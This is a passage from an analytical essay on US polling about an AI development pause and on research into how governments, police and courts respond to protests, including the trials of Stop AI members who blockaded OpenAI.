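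That introduction presents only one side's case, so YouGov ran a second survey that month with three versions of the question. Support was 61 per cent among people who read the original introduction, 60 per cent among those who read arguments for and against, and 58 per cent among those who read no introduction. The endorsement of technology leaders therefore added three points at most. Support among people who read the original introduction differed by eight points between the two surveys, which is more than any effect of the wording.

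But all three versions used the word "pause", so the test doesn't show how people would have reacted if YouGov had called the six-month pause a ban or a moratorium.

### How long, and on what conditions?

Later polls asked about halts with no fixed end. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* covers a poll from the summer of 2025, and FLI published Bryson Gillette's survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), that autumn. Two more polls followed in September 2026, one on superintelligence (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026) and one on a bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026).

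| What people supported | When and whom | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" (YouGov) | April 2023, 20,810 adults | 69% |
| A "temporary pause" on AI that "can outperform humans at most tasks", lasting "until stronger regulations are in place" (Verasight) | July–August 2025, 1,509 adults | 67% |
| An "immediate pause" until "safety is proven" (Bryson Gillette) | September–October 2025, 2,000 adults | Just under two-thirds |
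| Never developing superhuman AI (Bryson Gillette) | The same survey | 30% |
| Opposition to companies building superintelligence (Mousicos) | September 2026, 1,000 registered voters | 58% |
| A bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence (Common Dreams) | September 2026, voters | 68% |

The length of a proposed pause seems to make little difference to public support. About two-thirds of people supported a six-month pause, and about the same share supported a pause until developers prove that AI is safe, which might never end. Many of them probably weren't thinking about the length. Someone who agrees to wait for proof of safety may assume that it will arrive fairly soon.

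Public support depends partly on whether a ban would be permanent. When Bryson Gillette asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 64 per cent chose one of the two most cautious answers, which were that developers should wait until they had confirmed it was safe and controllable, or that they should never build it. Only 30 per cent chose "never", so about 34 per cent would accept superhuman AI on those terms. FLI and PauseAI propose halts that could end, so they can reasonably count both groups as supporters for now. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, so it can count only the 30 per cent who chose "never".

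In the same survey, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. Those shares add up to far more than 100 per cent, so at least a third of adults must have supported both, even though a company can't both continue development and stop immediately. These people were probably expressing a general wish for caution, and their answers don't show which policy they would choose.

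People who knew more about AI wanted more caution, but not a pause in particular. Bryson Gillette tested participants on what AI could already do. Among high scorers, 72 per cent wanted superhuman AI delayed until it is proven safe, or never built, compared with 49 per cent of low scorers. But an immediate pause was among the three most popular approaches only for low scorers, while high scorers most often supported regulating AI as governments regulate medicines. This suggests that PauseAI's volunteers, who spend much of their time explaining the technology to the public, might win more people over to strict licensing than to a halt.

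The two polls from September 2026 also need careful interpretation. Mousicos reports that the question defined superintelligence as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. A voter could oppose companies building such a system but not want a law against it, or could be happy for a government laboratory to build it. The Sanders–Casar bill combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence, so the 68 per cent doesn't show how many voters would support each part alone.

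### What is the alternative?

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 poll in which 1,007 likely voters chose between three policies, presented two at a time.

| Choice | Share choosing the first | Share choosing the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

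Support for a ban was three times as high when the alternative was no regulation as when it was safety standards. The word "temporary" may explain part of the increase, but the change in the alternative probably explains most of it. The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most voters favour measures for the safe deployment of AI over an outright ban. That is correct when safety standards are an option. If Congress keeps failing to pass any, voters are left to choose between a ban and no regulation, and that is when a ban gets the most support. Companies that lobby against testing rules may therefore be making a ban more popular.

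The institute offered the policies in pairs, so its results can't show how people would choose among all three. The experiments on extreme policies suggest that adding a ban would make standards look moderate and win over some people who would otherwise choose no regulation. But a ban would also draw away some of the 21 per cent who prefer it to standards. Only 8 per cent chose no regulation over standards, so standards could easily lose more first choices than they gained.

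Narrower rules get wide support when people consider them alone. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that in August 2026 about three-quarters of Americans wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to judge people, and fewer than 6 per cent disagreed. More people oppose a pause, though still not many. Verasight found 16 per cent against and 17 per cent unsure.

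Support for more regulation also crosses party lines. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 68 per cent of adults thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Among Republicans, the share was 58 per cent, up from 53 per cent a few months earlier.

### "Too fast" does not mean "stop"

Campaigners for a pause may cite a different kind of poll, on the speed of AI development. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought it was too fast. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too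 quickly* reports 63 per cent for February.

The question covered the speed of AI development but no remedies. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want a moratorium, more testing, a slower release of new products, or help for people who lose their jobs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers another poll from that September, reports that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not to stop it. In the AP-NORC poll itself, about half of adults said that promoting technological innovation should be a highly important goal for the government, which suggests that they didn't all want development to halt.

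People who worry about the pace of AI worry about different things. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. His main concern was losing his job, and he imagined self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. A pause in training frontier models would do little to protect his job if the software that drives those trucks already works. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. PauseAI's demand mainly addresses the concern about human control.

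### The cost of falling behind China

Most poll questions about a pause don't mention a downside. Opponents would argue that a pause could let China take the lead, but pollsters have tested that argument mainly against milder policies. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters wanted AI developed carefully to manage the risks, and two in ten wanted it developed rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. "Careful" is easy to agree with, but a blunter question had a similar result. According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Even with that warning, more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it.

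The argument does persuade some people. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling organisation, asked participants the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, a large change for a single argument, but only to 33 per cent.

This argument would probably reduce support for a pause more than it does for stricter rules. Rules might slow American companies by months, while a halt that China did not join would stop them altogether. Pause groups answer that they want an international agreement, but America's New Majority Project also found that 74 per cent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with one. Pollsters could better test PauseAI's demand by asking separately about a pause with China, a pause without China,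 and a pause with inspections to catch cheating, since the answers could be very different.

### The votes on data centres

Unlike answers to a poll, votes have consequences. On 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local ballot measures that would restrict data centre construction in various ways. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

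These votes show that people will support severe limits on the AI industry when they have a lawful way to impose them, and no group needed to block roads to win. The votes may overstate national support for such limits, however, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. In an early 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, well short of the near-unanimous pattern in November.

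The opponents' main complaints were about utility bills, water use and air pollution. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 per cent would support a new data centre in their area and 28 per cent would oppose it. Support fell to 23 per cent if the data centre raised their energy bill by $5 a month, and to 12 per cent if the increase was $50. Asked for their biggest concern, 29 per cent chose higher electricity costs and 21 per cent chose job losses.

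A company could meet much of the local opposition to data centres by paying for its own power supply, cooling its servers with less water, or building in another county. None of that would satisfy PauseAI, since the company would still train the same model. A treaty that stopped the largest training runs, meanwhile, might leave a town with a noisy data centre that runs existing models for customers. Someone who voted against a local data centre might join a pause group, but has not yet endorsed a pause.

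Concerns about electricity and AI overlap for some voters. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 57 per cent supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was to build it under no rules specific to AI. Rules on AI would not matter to voters who were concerned only about electricity.

### Is a pause radical?

Most Americans do not see a temporary pause as a radical demand. About two-thirds support one when pollsters ask directly, and few firmly oppose it. Most would still prefer safety standards, and only a minority favor a permanent ban. Simpson and colleagues' experiments, in which radical agendas reduced support, are therefore probably a poor guide to how the public will respond to PauseAI, although they may be a better guide for Stop AI.

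Most federal officials see a pause as radical, even though members of Congress have sponsored one in the Sanders–Casar bill and some company leaders have backed a slowdown. President Trump has resisted slowing AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Mousicos notes that the Trump administration has largely avoided regulating AI and that no federal AI law had passed by the end of October 2026. With so little regulation in place, even mandatory testing is a considerable step.

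The official objection is mostly about feasibility. If one country stops and the other continues, the one that stopped falls behind, so critics of a moratorium argue that each country will race whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dispute this with a model of two states that can each race or pause. Two of the seven authors work with FLI, which campaigns for a prohibition. They set the value of winning safely at 1, assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and call the cost of that catastrophe C. In a simplified version of their calculation, a state that was certain to finish ahead would expect a payoff of:

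0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C

This is negative once C is above about 5.7. A government that thought losing control of superintelligence was ten times as bad as victory was good would be better off without such a victory. When C is lower, both governments may prefer a joint pause to a race but still race, because each fears that the other will cheat. Roussel and colleagues accept that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited. In their model, though, officials could come to see a pause as realistic without becoming more idealistic, if they thought the danger was greater or could check that China had stopped.

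Voters who want a pause have no obvious way to tell Washington. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans to handle it. Another 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and the largest group, 39 per cent, trusted neither party.

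## When do governments concede, and when do they repress?

Popular demands often go unmet because officials and company managers also consider what they would lose by agreeing. Campaigners can try to make refusal more damaging, but their targets may call the police instead of giving in. Researchers have studied these decisions mostly through records of real protests. Unlike opinion experiments, these records show how governments and police behaved, but they make it harder to tell what caused what.

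### Giving in or holding out

In a 2010 book on the American civil rights movement, the political scientist Joseph Luders argued that the target of a campaign weighs what it expects to lose by granting a demand (the concession cost) against what it expects to lose if it refuses and the protest continues (the disruption cost). He combined the two costs to predict four responses, which Turner and De Fazio's *Vacillators or Resisters?* summarises in a table like this one.

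| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low disruption cost | Conformers follow local custom | Resisters hold out firmly |
| High disruption cost | Accommodators grant the demand | Vacillators switch between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

Suppose the owner of a segregated lunch counter loses $2,000 a week to a sit-in and expects it to last ten weeks, so holding out would cost $20,000. If the owner expects desegregating to lose $15,000 in business from white customers, conceding is cheaper. Now suppose the protesters also want the store to hire Black staff at every level, and the owner thinks this would raise the loss to $30,000. Holding out is then cheaper, even though the sit-in is the same.

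The owner's third option is repression, which here means calling the police. Suppose this costs $5,000 in legal fees and bad publicity but ends the sit-in after two weeks. The total is $5,000 + 2 × $2,000 = $9,000, which is less than the cost of desegregating. But if the arrests attract more protesters and the sit-in lasts ten weeks anyway, the total is $25,000, more than the cost of either holding out or desegregating. The owner therefore has to guess whether repression will work.

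Whether conceding is worthwhile also depends on what other businesses do. If every lunch counter in town desegregated on the same day, customers who objected would have nowhere else to go, and an owner might expect to lose only $3,000 by conceding. Two weeks of protest would then be enough to make conceding worthwhile. *Local Struggles* (Luders 2012), a chapter of the book, describes targets estimating both their own exposure to the protest and what third parties would do.

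The same tactics could therefore succeed in one place and fail in another. Sit-ins in Greensboro, North Carolina, ended segregated seating at the downtown lunch counters after several months. Voter registration drives succeeded in Atlanta but failed badly in Greenwood, Mississippi (Luders, *Patterns of Regional Change*, 2012). Luders sees a movement as a collection of bundles, each combining a demand and a tactic, with its own costs. This is close to treating demands and tactics as separate scales, since the demand largely determines the concession cost and the tactic the disruption cost.

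Turner and De Fazio tested the model on Northern Ireland in 1968, where a civil rights movement wanted fair access to public housing and a vote for every adult in local elections. On 5 October police attacked marchers in Derry with batons, an Irish television crew filmed the attack, and two days of rioting followed. The British government pressed Northern Ireland's prime minister, Terence O'Neill, for reform. On 13 November his government banned all marches in Derry for a month except "customary" ones, so its loyalist supporters could still parade. Nine days later O'Neill announced a plan to allocate housing more fairly, but it did not give every adult a local vote.

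Luders's model predicts this mixture of repression and partial concession when both costs are high. The plan also divided the movement. Moderate groups responded with a truce, while the more radical People's Democracy planned another march.

William Craig, the minister behind the ban, fits the model less well. He faced pressure from both sides, so according to the model he should have vacillated, but he opposed the movement consistently, even when he lost his post for it. Turner and De Fazio conclude that Luders neglected ideology and emotion. A defender of the model could reply that Craig depended on hard-line loyalists, so his concession costs were higher than O'Neill's. But anyone who raises the estimated concession costs whenever a politician refuses to concede can explain every outcome, so the model makes a prediction only if someone estimates those costs beforehand.

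### Protests in 161 countries

Graig Klein and Patrick Regan applied a similar model in 2018 to 10,133 protests in 161 countries between 1990 and 2014. They based the disruption cost on a protest's size, length and location, since a long protest in a capital city affects more people than a short one in a village. They based the concession cost on the severity of the demand, whether it was recurring, and whether the protesters were violent. They defined repression as beating, shooting or killing protesters. Klein gives the predicted frequency of each response in *Accommodating the Hong Kong Protests, It’s Not Too Surprising*.

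| Costs | Repression | Accommodation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest concession cost | 2.5% | 11% |
| Highest concession cost | 29% | 2.5% |
| Lowest disruption cost | About 10% | 3% |
| Highest disruption cost | About 10% | 17% |
| Both costs high | 34% | 6% |

Greater disruption made accommodation almost six times as likely and left the risk of repression unchanged. This is encouraging for disruptive protesters only if the government would lose little by granting their demands. When protests were very disruptive and governments had much to lose by conceding, they were over five times as likely to repress a protest as to accommodate it.

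Most protests achieved nothing immediate. When both costs were low, the model predicted that the government would disregard the protest 75 per cent of the time, and even the most disruptive protests had only about a one in six chance of accommodation. Accommodation in these data can also mean that officials only agreed to discuss the demand at a formal meeting, so the share of protesters who got what they wanted was lower than the accommodation rate.

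Klein used the model to explain events in Hong Kong in 2019. Protesters there had five main demands, none of which explicitly called for the chief executive, Carrie Lam, to resign. They marched in huge numbers and repeatedly shut down the airport. On 4 September Lam withdrew the bill that had started the protests, a proposal to let the government send suspects to mainland China for trial. Klein considered this a likely result of moderate concession costs and high disruption costs, but warned that the accommodation might not last. The government never granted the other four demands, and in June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law that the police used to arrest many of the city's leading democrats. A dataset that records the response to each protest can count the withdrawal as a success without recording the later crackdown.

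### Separating demands from violence

Klein and Regan's measure of concession cost combines how radical the demands are with how radical the tactics are. They scored demands 1 for disputes over wages, taxes or social restrictions, 2 for complaints about police brutality or the political process, and 3 for calls to remove a politician. If violence and repetition each add one point, a peaceful, first-time call for a president to resign scores 3, and so does a violent protest over wages by people who have protested about them before. The 29 per cent risk of repression at the highest concession cost could therefore come from the demands, the violence or the repetition.

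In *Violence, What is It Good for?* (2023), Onursal, Hobbs and Wright used a later version of the same data, with violence and the severity of demands as separate variables. They divided the protests into three sets by how recently the country had last had a violent protest, and compared the odds that a government would repress or accommodate a protest instead of ignoring it.

Violence by protesters greatly increased repression, which in this study also included arrests and crowd dispersal. The coefficients across the three sets imply that the odds of repression were 11 to 19 times as high when protesters were violent. Each step up the scale of demands raised the odds by only 13 to 21 per cent, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The estimates are consistent with demands having a moderate effect on repression, but not one nearly as large as the effect of violence.

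Governments were less likely to give in to severe demands. In two of the three sets of protests, each step up the severity scale reduced the odds of accommodation by 40 to 45 per cent. In the third set, protests less than 94 days after a violent one, the severity of the demand made no difference. Violence had no clear effect on accommodation in two of the sets and made it more likely in the other.

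These results suggest that radical demands mainly make governments more likely to refuse, while violence mainly makes them more likely to repress. This difference was not visible in Klein and Regan's combined index. But the results probably exaggerate the effect of violence, because police sometimes start the fighting. The rioting in Derry followed a baton charge, but a coder who saw only that protesters were violent and police used force could easily conclude that the violence provoked the police.

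The data cover violence but have no separate measure of blockades or other nonviolent disruption. The closest substitute is how long a protest lasted. Protests that continued for more than a day had about three times the odds of accommodation, and their risk of repression was not significantly higher. This comparison probably overstates how much persistence helps, because the government's response can determine a protest's length. A government may let a protest continue because it intends to negotiate, or crush it on the first day.

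Onursal and colleagues conclude that violence can make governments more accommodating, especially in democracies. When they counted protests by country and year, each additional violent protest was associated with about 5 per cent more accommodations. But these yearly models did not control for the total number of protests. A country with forty protests in a year has more opportunities for both violence and accommodation than a country with two, even if violence does not make governments more accommodating.

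They also argue that violence increases accommodation later, because governments come to fear escalation. Their evidence is that violence increased accommodation in protests held between about three and six months after the last violent protest. This was the only one of the three sets of protests to show an increase, and the result was barely significant, so it could easily be chance.

### Gamson's 53 groups

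A government may ignore all of a group's marches and still adopt the group's policy ten years later. William Gamson allowed for this in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) by following whole organisations instead of single protests. He studied 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945, many of them trade unions. A group could succeed by winning acceptance, meaning that its opponents recognised it as a legitimate representative, or by winning new advantages for the people it represented. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, reports that 58 per cent of the groups achieved at least one of these.

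Among the groups Gamson studied, those that wanted to displace their opponents, for example by removing an employer or an official, usually failed. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) reports, however, that groups that used violence or other unruly tactics did better than average, while groups that suffered violence did worse. Gamson also looked at "constraints", actions such as strikes and boycotts that put the target at a disadvantage. The textbook chapter reports that nonviolent constraints were more strongly associated with success than violent ones.

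Researchers who reanalysed Gamson's published data have mostly confirmed his result on goals. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, found that groups that threatened to replace or destroy established groups were usually unsuccessful. Whether a group had such a goal was the best predictor of its success, ahead of its number of allies and whether it avoided internal splits. Mirowsky and Ross (1981) also found beliefs and goals especially important. Third-party support helped most groups in their analysis, but not those that wanted revolution or wanted to displace their opponents. Frey and colleagues (1992) reached a similar conclusion about displacement, using three versions of the data.

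The result on tactics is less secure. Willingness to use sanctions ranked last among the five main predictors in Steedly and Foley's analysis, and including violence did little to improve their predictions because established groups reacted to it unpredictably. In a 1980 reanalysis, Jack Goldstone found that neither tactics nor organisation affected success, and argued that groups succeeded when the whole country was in crisis. The original association may not mean that unruliness works, since a union that already expects to win can risk being more aggressive than one that is about to collapse.

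Studies of other protests conflict too. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998) reports that violence seems to have hurt strikers in the United States and in Italy between 1878 and 1903, but that violent strikes were more successful in France. Studies of the American urban riots of the 1960s found that spending on policing increased in some cases and spending on welfare in others. The sociologists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that disorder wins concessions for poor people, but that governments usually withdraw them once the disorder ends.

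Some of the disagreement may come from who else was involved. In a study of 212 American protests against public officials between 1960 and 1971, Paul Schumaker found that disruption worked better when third parties stayed out of the dispute or were unsympathetic. It worked less well when third parties supported the protesters or might have come to support them. Pause groups have more to lose by annoying people than groups with no potential allies do, because about two-thirds of Americans support their main demand in polls.

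Displacement is also a narrower category than radical demands. A union that wanted to double wages made a radical demand but left the employer in charge. Neither PauseAI nor Stop AI wants to replace the managers of AI companies. But Steedly and Foley's displacement category included groups that threatened to destroy their opponents, and a permanent ban on frontier AI might destroy a company that does little else. Google could survive on advertising, while Anthropic would lose most of its reason to exist. If the pattern among Gamson's groups holds for AI, a ban should meet more determined resistance from Anthropic than from Google, even though Anthropic has publicly shown more sympathy for a pause.

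### How police respond

Police usually decide what happens at a protest, though politicians may decide whether to grant its demands. In *Protest under fire?*, Earl, Soule and McCarthy (2003) studied protests in New York State between 1968 and 1973, a period with a reputation for heavy-handed policing, and found that police did not attend most of them. Police were most likely to attend protests that were large or used confrontational tactics.

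*Protesting the Police* (Reynolds-Stenson 2017) provides separate estimates for radical claims and confrontational tactics. It covers 7,463 protests reported by the *New York Times* that took place in the same state between 1960 and 1995. It estimates how likely police were to attend a protest and, if they attended, how likely they were to make arrests or use force. Multiplying the two gives the approximate chance that police attended and then made arrests or used force, shown in the last column of the table. The baseline is a protest of average size with none of the other features listed.

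| Feature of the protest | Police attend | Police intervene if there | Police attend and intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 7% | 31% | 2% |
| Radical claim, other than against police brutality | 9% | 39% | 4% |
| Claim against police brutality | 13% | 43% | 6% |
| Violence by protesters | 24% | 44% | 11% |
| Confrontational tactics | 30% | 60% | 18% |

Confrontational tactics made police intervention about eight times as likely, while radical claims made it less than twice as likely. The results from protests around the world show a similar contrast, although they concern violence rather than confrontation. Some of the effect of confrontation is ordinary law enforcement. Sit-ins are often illegal, and participants may expect or even want to be arrested, so a high arrest rate doesn't necessarily mean that police were trying to suppress the cause.

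Radical claims did attract more police attention when they threatened the police themselves. Protests against police brutality were nearly twice as likely as the baseline protest to have police present. Earl and Soule had already proposed in 2006 that police respond more to threats to public order and to their own position than to threats to politicians. By this logic, a demand to close an AI company should not draw much police response, even if it alarms the company, unless the protesters also block a road.

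Newspapers are an imperfect source for this research because reporters are more likely to cover large or dramatic protests, and may be more likely to mention police when there is a confrontation. The *Times* probably missed many quiet protests, including some for radical causes where no police were present. The real risk from a radical demand could therefore be even smaller than the estimates suggest.

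Some scholars propose that authorities repress the weak because a group without money, allies or press coverage cannot hold them accountable. If so, a tiny organisation like Stop AI would be at special risk whatever it did. The evidence for this theory is mixed. *Repressing Protest* (Ayoub 2010) compared weakness and threat as explanations for the repression of Western European protests between 1975 and 1989. Threat explained repression better, particularly threats that police faced at the protest itself, while weakness mattered only occasionally and in some countries. In New York, police were more likely to attend protests by minority groups, which researchers often classify as weak, but no more likely to intervene once there.

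Police in New York attended large protests more often than small ones but were less likely to make arrests or use force at them, perhaps because starting a fight with thousands of people is risky. AI protests with a couple of dozen participants don't have this protection.

Arrests may not discourage a movement for long. In *The Impacts of Repression*, Earl and Soule (2010) examined how five police strategies affected the number of later protests. The effects differed between movements, were strongest in the very short term, and were mostly undetectable after several weeks. But the study measured the number of protests, and a movement can keep protesting while its most experienced members are in court or prison.

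### Public support for repression

Officials have less reason to hold back if voters want a crackdown. In October 2020 the criminologists Christi Metcalfe and Justin Pickett asked 1,000 American adults to read a description of a protest and say how police should respond. The descriptions varied randomly in the protest's goal, size and length, and in whether the protesters delayed traffic, carried weapons, damaged property or assaulted people. The American Society of Criminology's *Public Opposes Repressive Policing of Protesters* summarises the results.

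Most participants did not fear the protesters and preferred supervision to force. The most popular police measure was setting up a border around the protest, and the least popular was breaking it up with weapons such as rubber bullets and tear gas. But participants were more afraid, and more supportive of repression, when the protesters delayed traffic, carried guns or broke the law. A blockade can therefore make repression less politically risky for a government, even if nobody is hurt.

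Two of the four protest goals supported Black Lives Matter or immigrants. These goals increased support for repression among participants with high racial resentment and reduced it among those with little. A goal that half the public hates and half likes might therefore seem to have no effect on average.

The other two protest goals in Metcalfe and Pickett's experiment concerned Confederate symbols and Covid-19 rules, so they compared different causes rather than moderate and radical versions of the same one. Their results can't show whether people would want police to treat a march for an AI ban more harshly than a march for AI testing. AI also divides the parties less than race does, since majorities of both Republicans and Democrats think the technology is developing too fast, so an AI group's demand may do less to make its opponents want a crackdown.

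### From street protest to regulating an industry

The findings on police apply fairly directly to AI protests. Officers outside an AI company face much the same decision as officers outside a bank or a government building, and they care more about whether protesters block the road than about the cause. In a democracy, however, AI protesters mainly risk arrest and prosecution rather than the beatings and shootings that Klein and Regan counted.

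The data on concessions are much harder to apply. They include only protests against a government by at least 50 people, which excludes both the two dozen people outside Dreamforce and the three who blocked OpenAI's doors. The scale for demands is also too crude for a dispute over regulation. Coders would probably classify both a request for safety reports and a call for a worldwide ban as complaints about the political process, so both would score 2. Klein and Regan's results therefore don't show whether a government is more likely to grant Encode's demands than Stop AI's.

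A government also has less to lose by regulating an industry than a president has by resigning. The president gives up power, while a government that restricts AI passes most of the cost on to companies. It may still lose tax revenue, investment and campaign donations, or worry about falling behind another country. But if the rule is popular, it may also win votes, and could then gain more than it loses by conceding. The outcomes of California's two AI bills fit Luders's model, with no need for disruption to explain them. Governor Newsom vetoed the broad bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one the next year, which required less of the companies and so gave him less to lose by approving it.

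Companies do sometimes give in to pressure. In 1995, Shell announced its plans for disposing of the Brent Spar, an offshore oil installation in the North Sea, and Greenpeace called for a boycott. Many drivers, especially in Germany, went to other petrol stations, and within weeks Shell abandoned the plan. Giugni cautions that a politician or some other third party might have influenced the decision, but Shell's loss of sales in several countries over a single installation it no longer needed seems enough to explain it.

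An AI company could make a similarly modest concession by publishing a safety report or delaying a product. Halting frontier development would cost it far more. A blocked door costs the company much less than a boycott, because staff can work from home and customers can keep using the product. Stop the AI Race lowers the cost of conceding by asking each company to pause only if its rivals do, much as the lunch-counter owner would lose fewer customers if every competitor desegregated too.

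A blockade also has to affect someone who can grant the demand. The lunch-counter owner in Greensboro was losing money and could end the protest by serving everyone. OpenAI can promise to pause its own training, but it cannot sign a treaty or stop a laboratory in China. The governments that could negotiate a treaty lose almost nothing when protesters sit down outside OpenAI's office.

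## How have governments, courts and companies treated AI campaigners?

Police and prosecutors have responded more to AI campaigners' tactics than to their demands, as research on earlier protests would predict. Companies have behaved differently, and one of the best-documented targets of their pressure is Encode, which is moderate in both its demands and its tactics. By late 2026 several company leaders had also moved part of the way towards the pause groups' position, though campaigners may have had little to do with it.

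### From a chained door to a jail sentence

Stop AI is radical in both demands and tactics, and its members have repeatedly had legal trouble. According to a Stop AI event notice, its founders, Kirchner and Reichstadter, were due to stand trial in January 2025 for three blockades at OpenAI the previous autumn. They had blocked a road once and an office entrance twice. The group expected a delay, and the founders were still awaiting trial when they returned to OpenAI in February.

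On 22 February 2025, members chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters shut and sat down in front of them. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* reports that OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. The protesters refused to move, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

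That offer is good evidence that the police did not object to the demand itself, because the same people could have made it outside the same building without being charged. The account comes from the prosecutor, who had an interest in making the police look reasonable, but it draws on trial testimony.

The case then took more than 15 months to reach a verdict. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* covers the case up to December 2025. By then the defence had served a subpoena on Sam Altman while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Kirchner had missed a hearing on 21 November, and a judge had issued a warrant for his arrest. On 4 December police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI's headquarters for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away, and the county jail held him without bond.

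Reichstadter was willing to break the law before he campaigned on AI. Goldman reports that in 2022 he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion. His history supports Freeman's view that a group's tactics may reveal more about its founders than about its goals.

Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who had spent about 40 years at City College of San Francisco, went on trial in June 2026. She was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. She faced up to a year in jail.

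Kaufmyn planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime if the defendant committed it to prevent something worse. In California the defendant must show, among other things, an emergency and the lack of an adequate legal alternative. The movement's lobbying makes the second condition harder to meet, because a prosecutor can cite ControlAI and PauseAI as proof that people can oppose the same technology lawfully. A judge had quashed the subpoena to Altman, but Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for the defence.

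The jury convicted Kaufmyn of all four misdemeanours, which Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) lists as interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse during a riot. The last charge does not necessarily involve violence, because the same section of California law covers anyone who stays at an unlawful assembly after a lawful order to leave.

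Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She also had to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that credits would cut her jail time to seven days, starting on 14 August. Her lawyer said that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment concerns about free speech. If so, the judge threw out the conviction most directly related to the protest's aim but left those for trespass and refusing to leave in place.

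Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* describes Kaufmyn as believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI development. But Reichstadter had been in jail the previous December, so it is safer to call Kaufmyn the first person known to have served a sentence for such a protest.

### Was the sentence about AI?

Another San Francisco case from the same summer is roughly comparable. In July 2026 a jury convicted seven of the protesters who had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge in April 2024 to demand an end to the siege of Gaza, finding them guilty of several misdemeanours. *Golden Gate Bridge Palestine protesters were looking at over 5 years* (David, 2026) reports that each received 30 days in jail, with an option to halve it, and six months' probation. The district attorney had also charged them with felony conspiracy, but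 dropped that charge after the jury deadlocked.

The bridge protesters therefore faced about twice as much jail time as Kaufmyn, for a blockade that caused far more disruption. They stopped traffic on one of the city's main routes, while Stop AI chained the doors of OpenAI's offices on a Saturday, when they were closed. Relative to the disruption, Kaufmyn's sentence was harsher. This is weak evidence that her cause counted against her, because the judges, juries and charges differed, and her trial came about two months after an attack on Altman that might have affected jurors' views of AI protesters. The bridge case does show that a San Francisco court will jail people for a nonviolent blockade that has nothing to do with AI.

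Campaigners with complaints other than Stop AI's fear of extinction have also been arrested while occupying company property. In August 2026 police arrested 13 students at OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington, according to GeekWire's *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*. Common Dreams quoted a complaint from the protest about jobs after college and clean drinking water. If the students wanted only protection from those harms, their protest combined disruptive tactics with a fairly limited demand, which is otherwise rare in AI campaigning.

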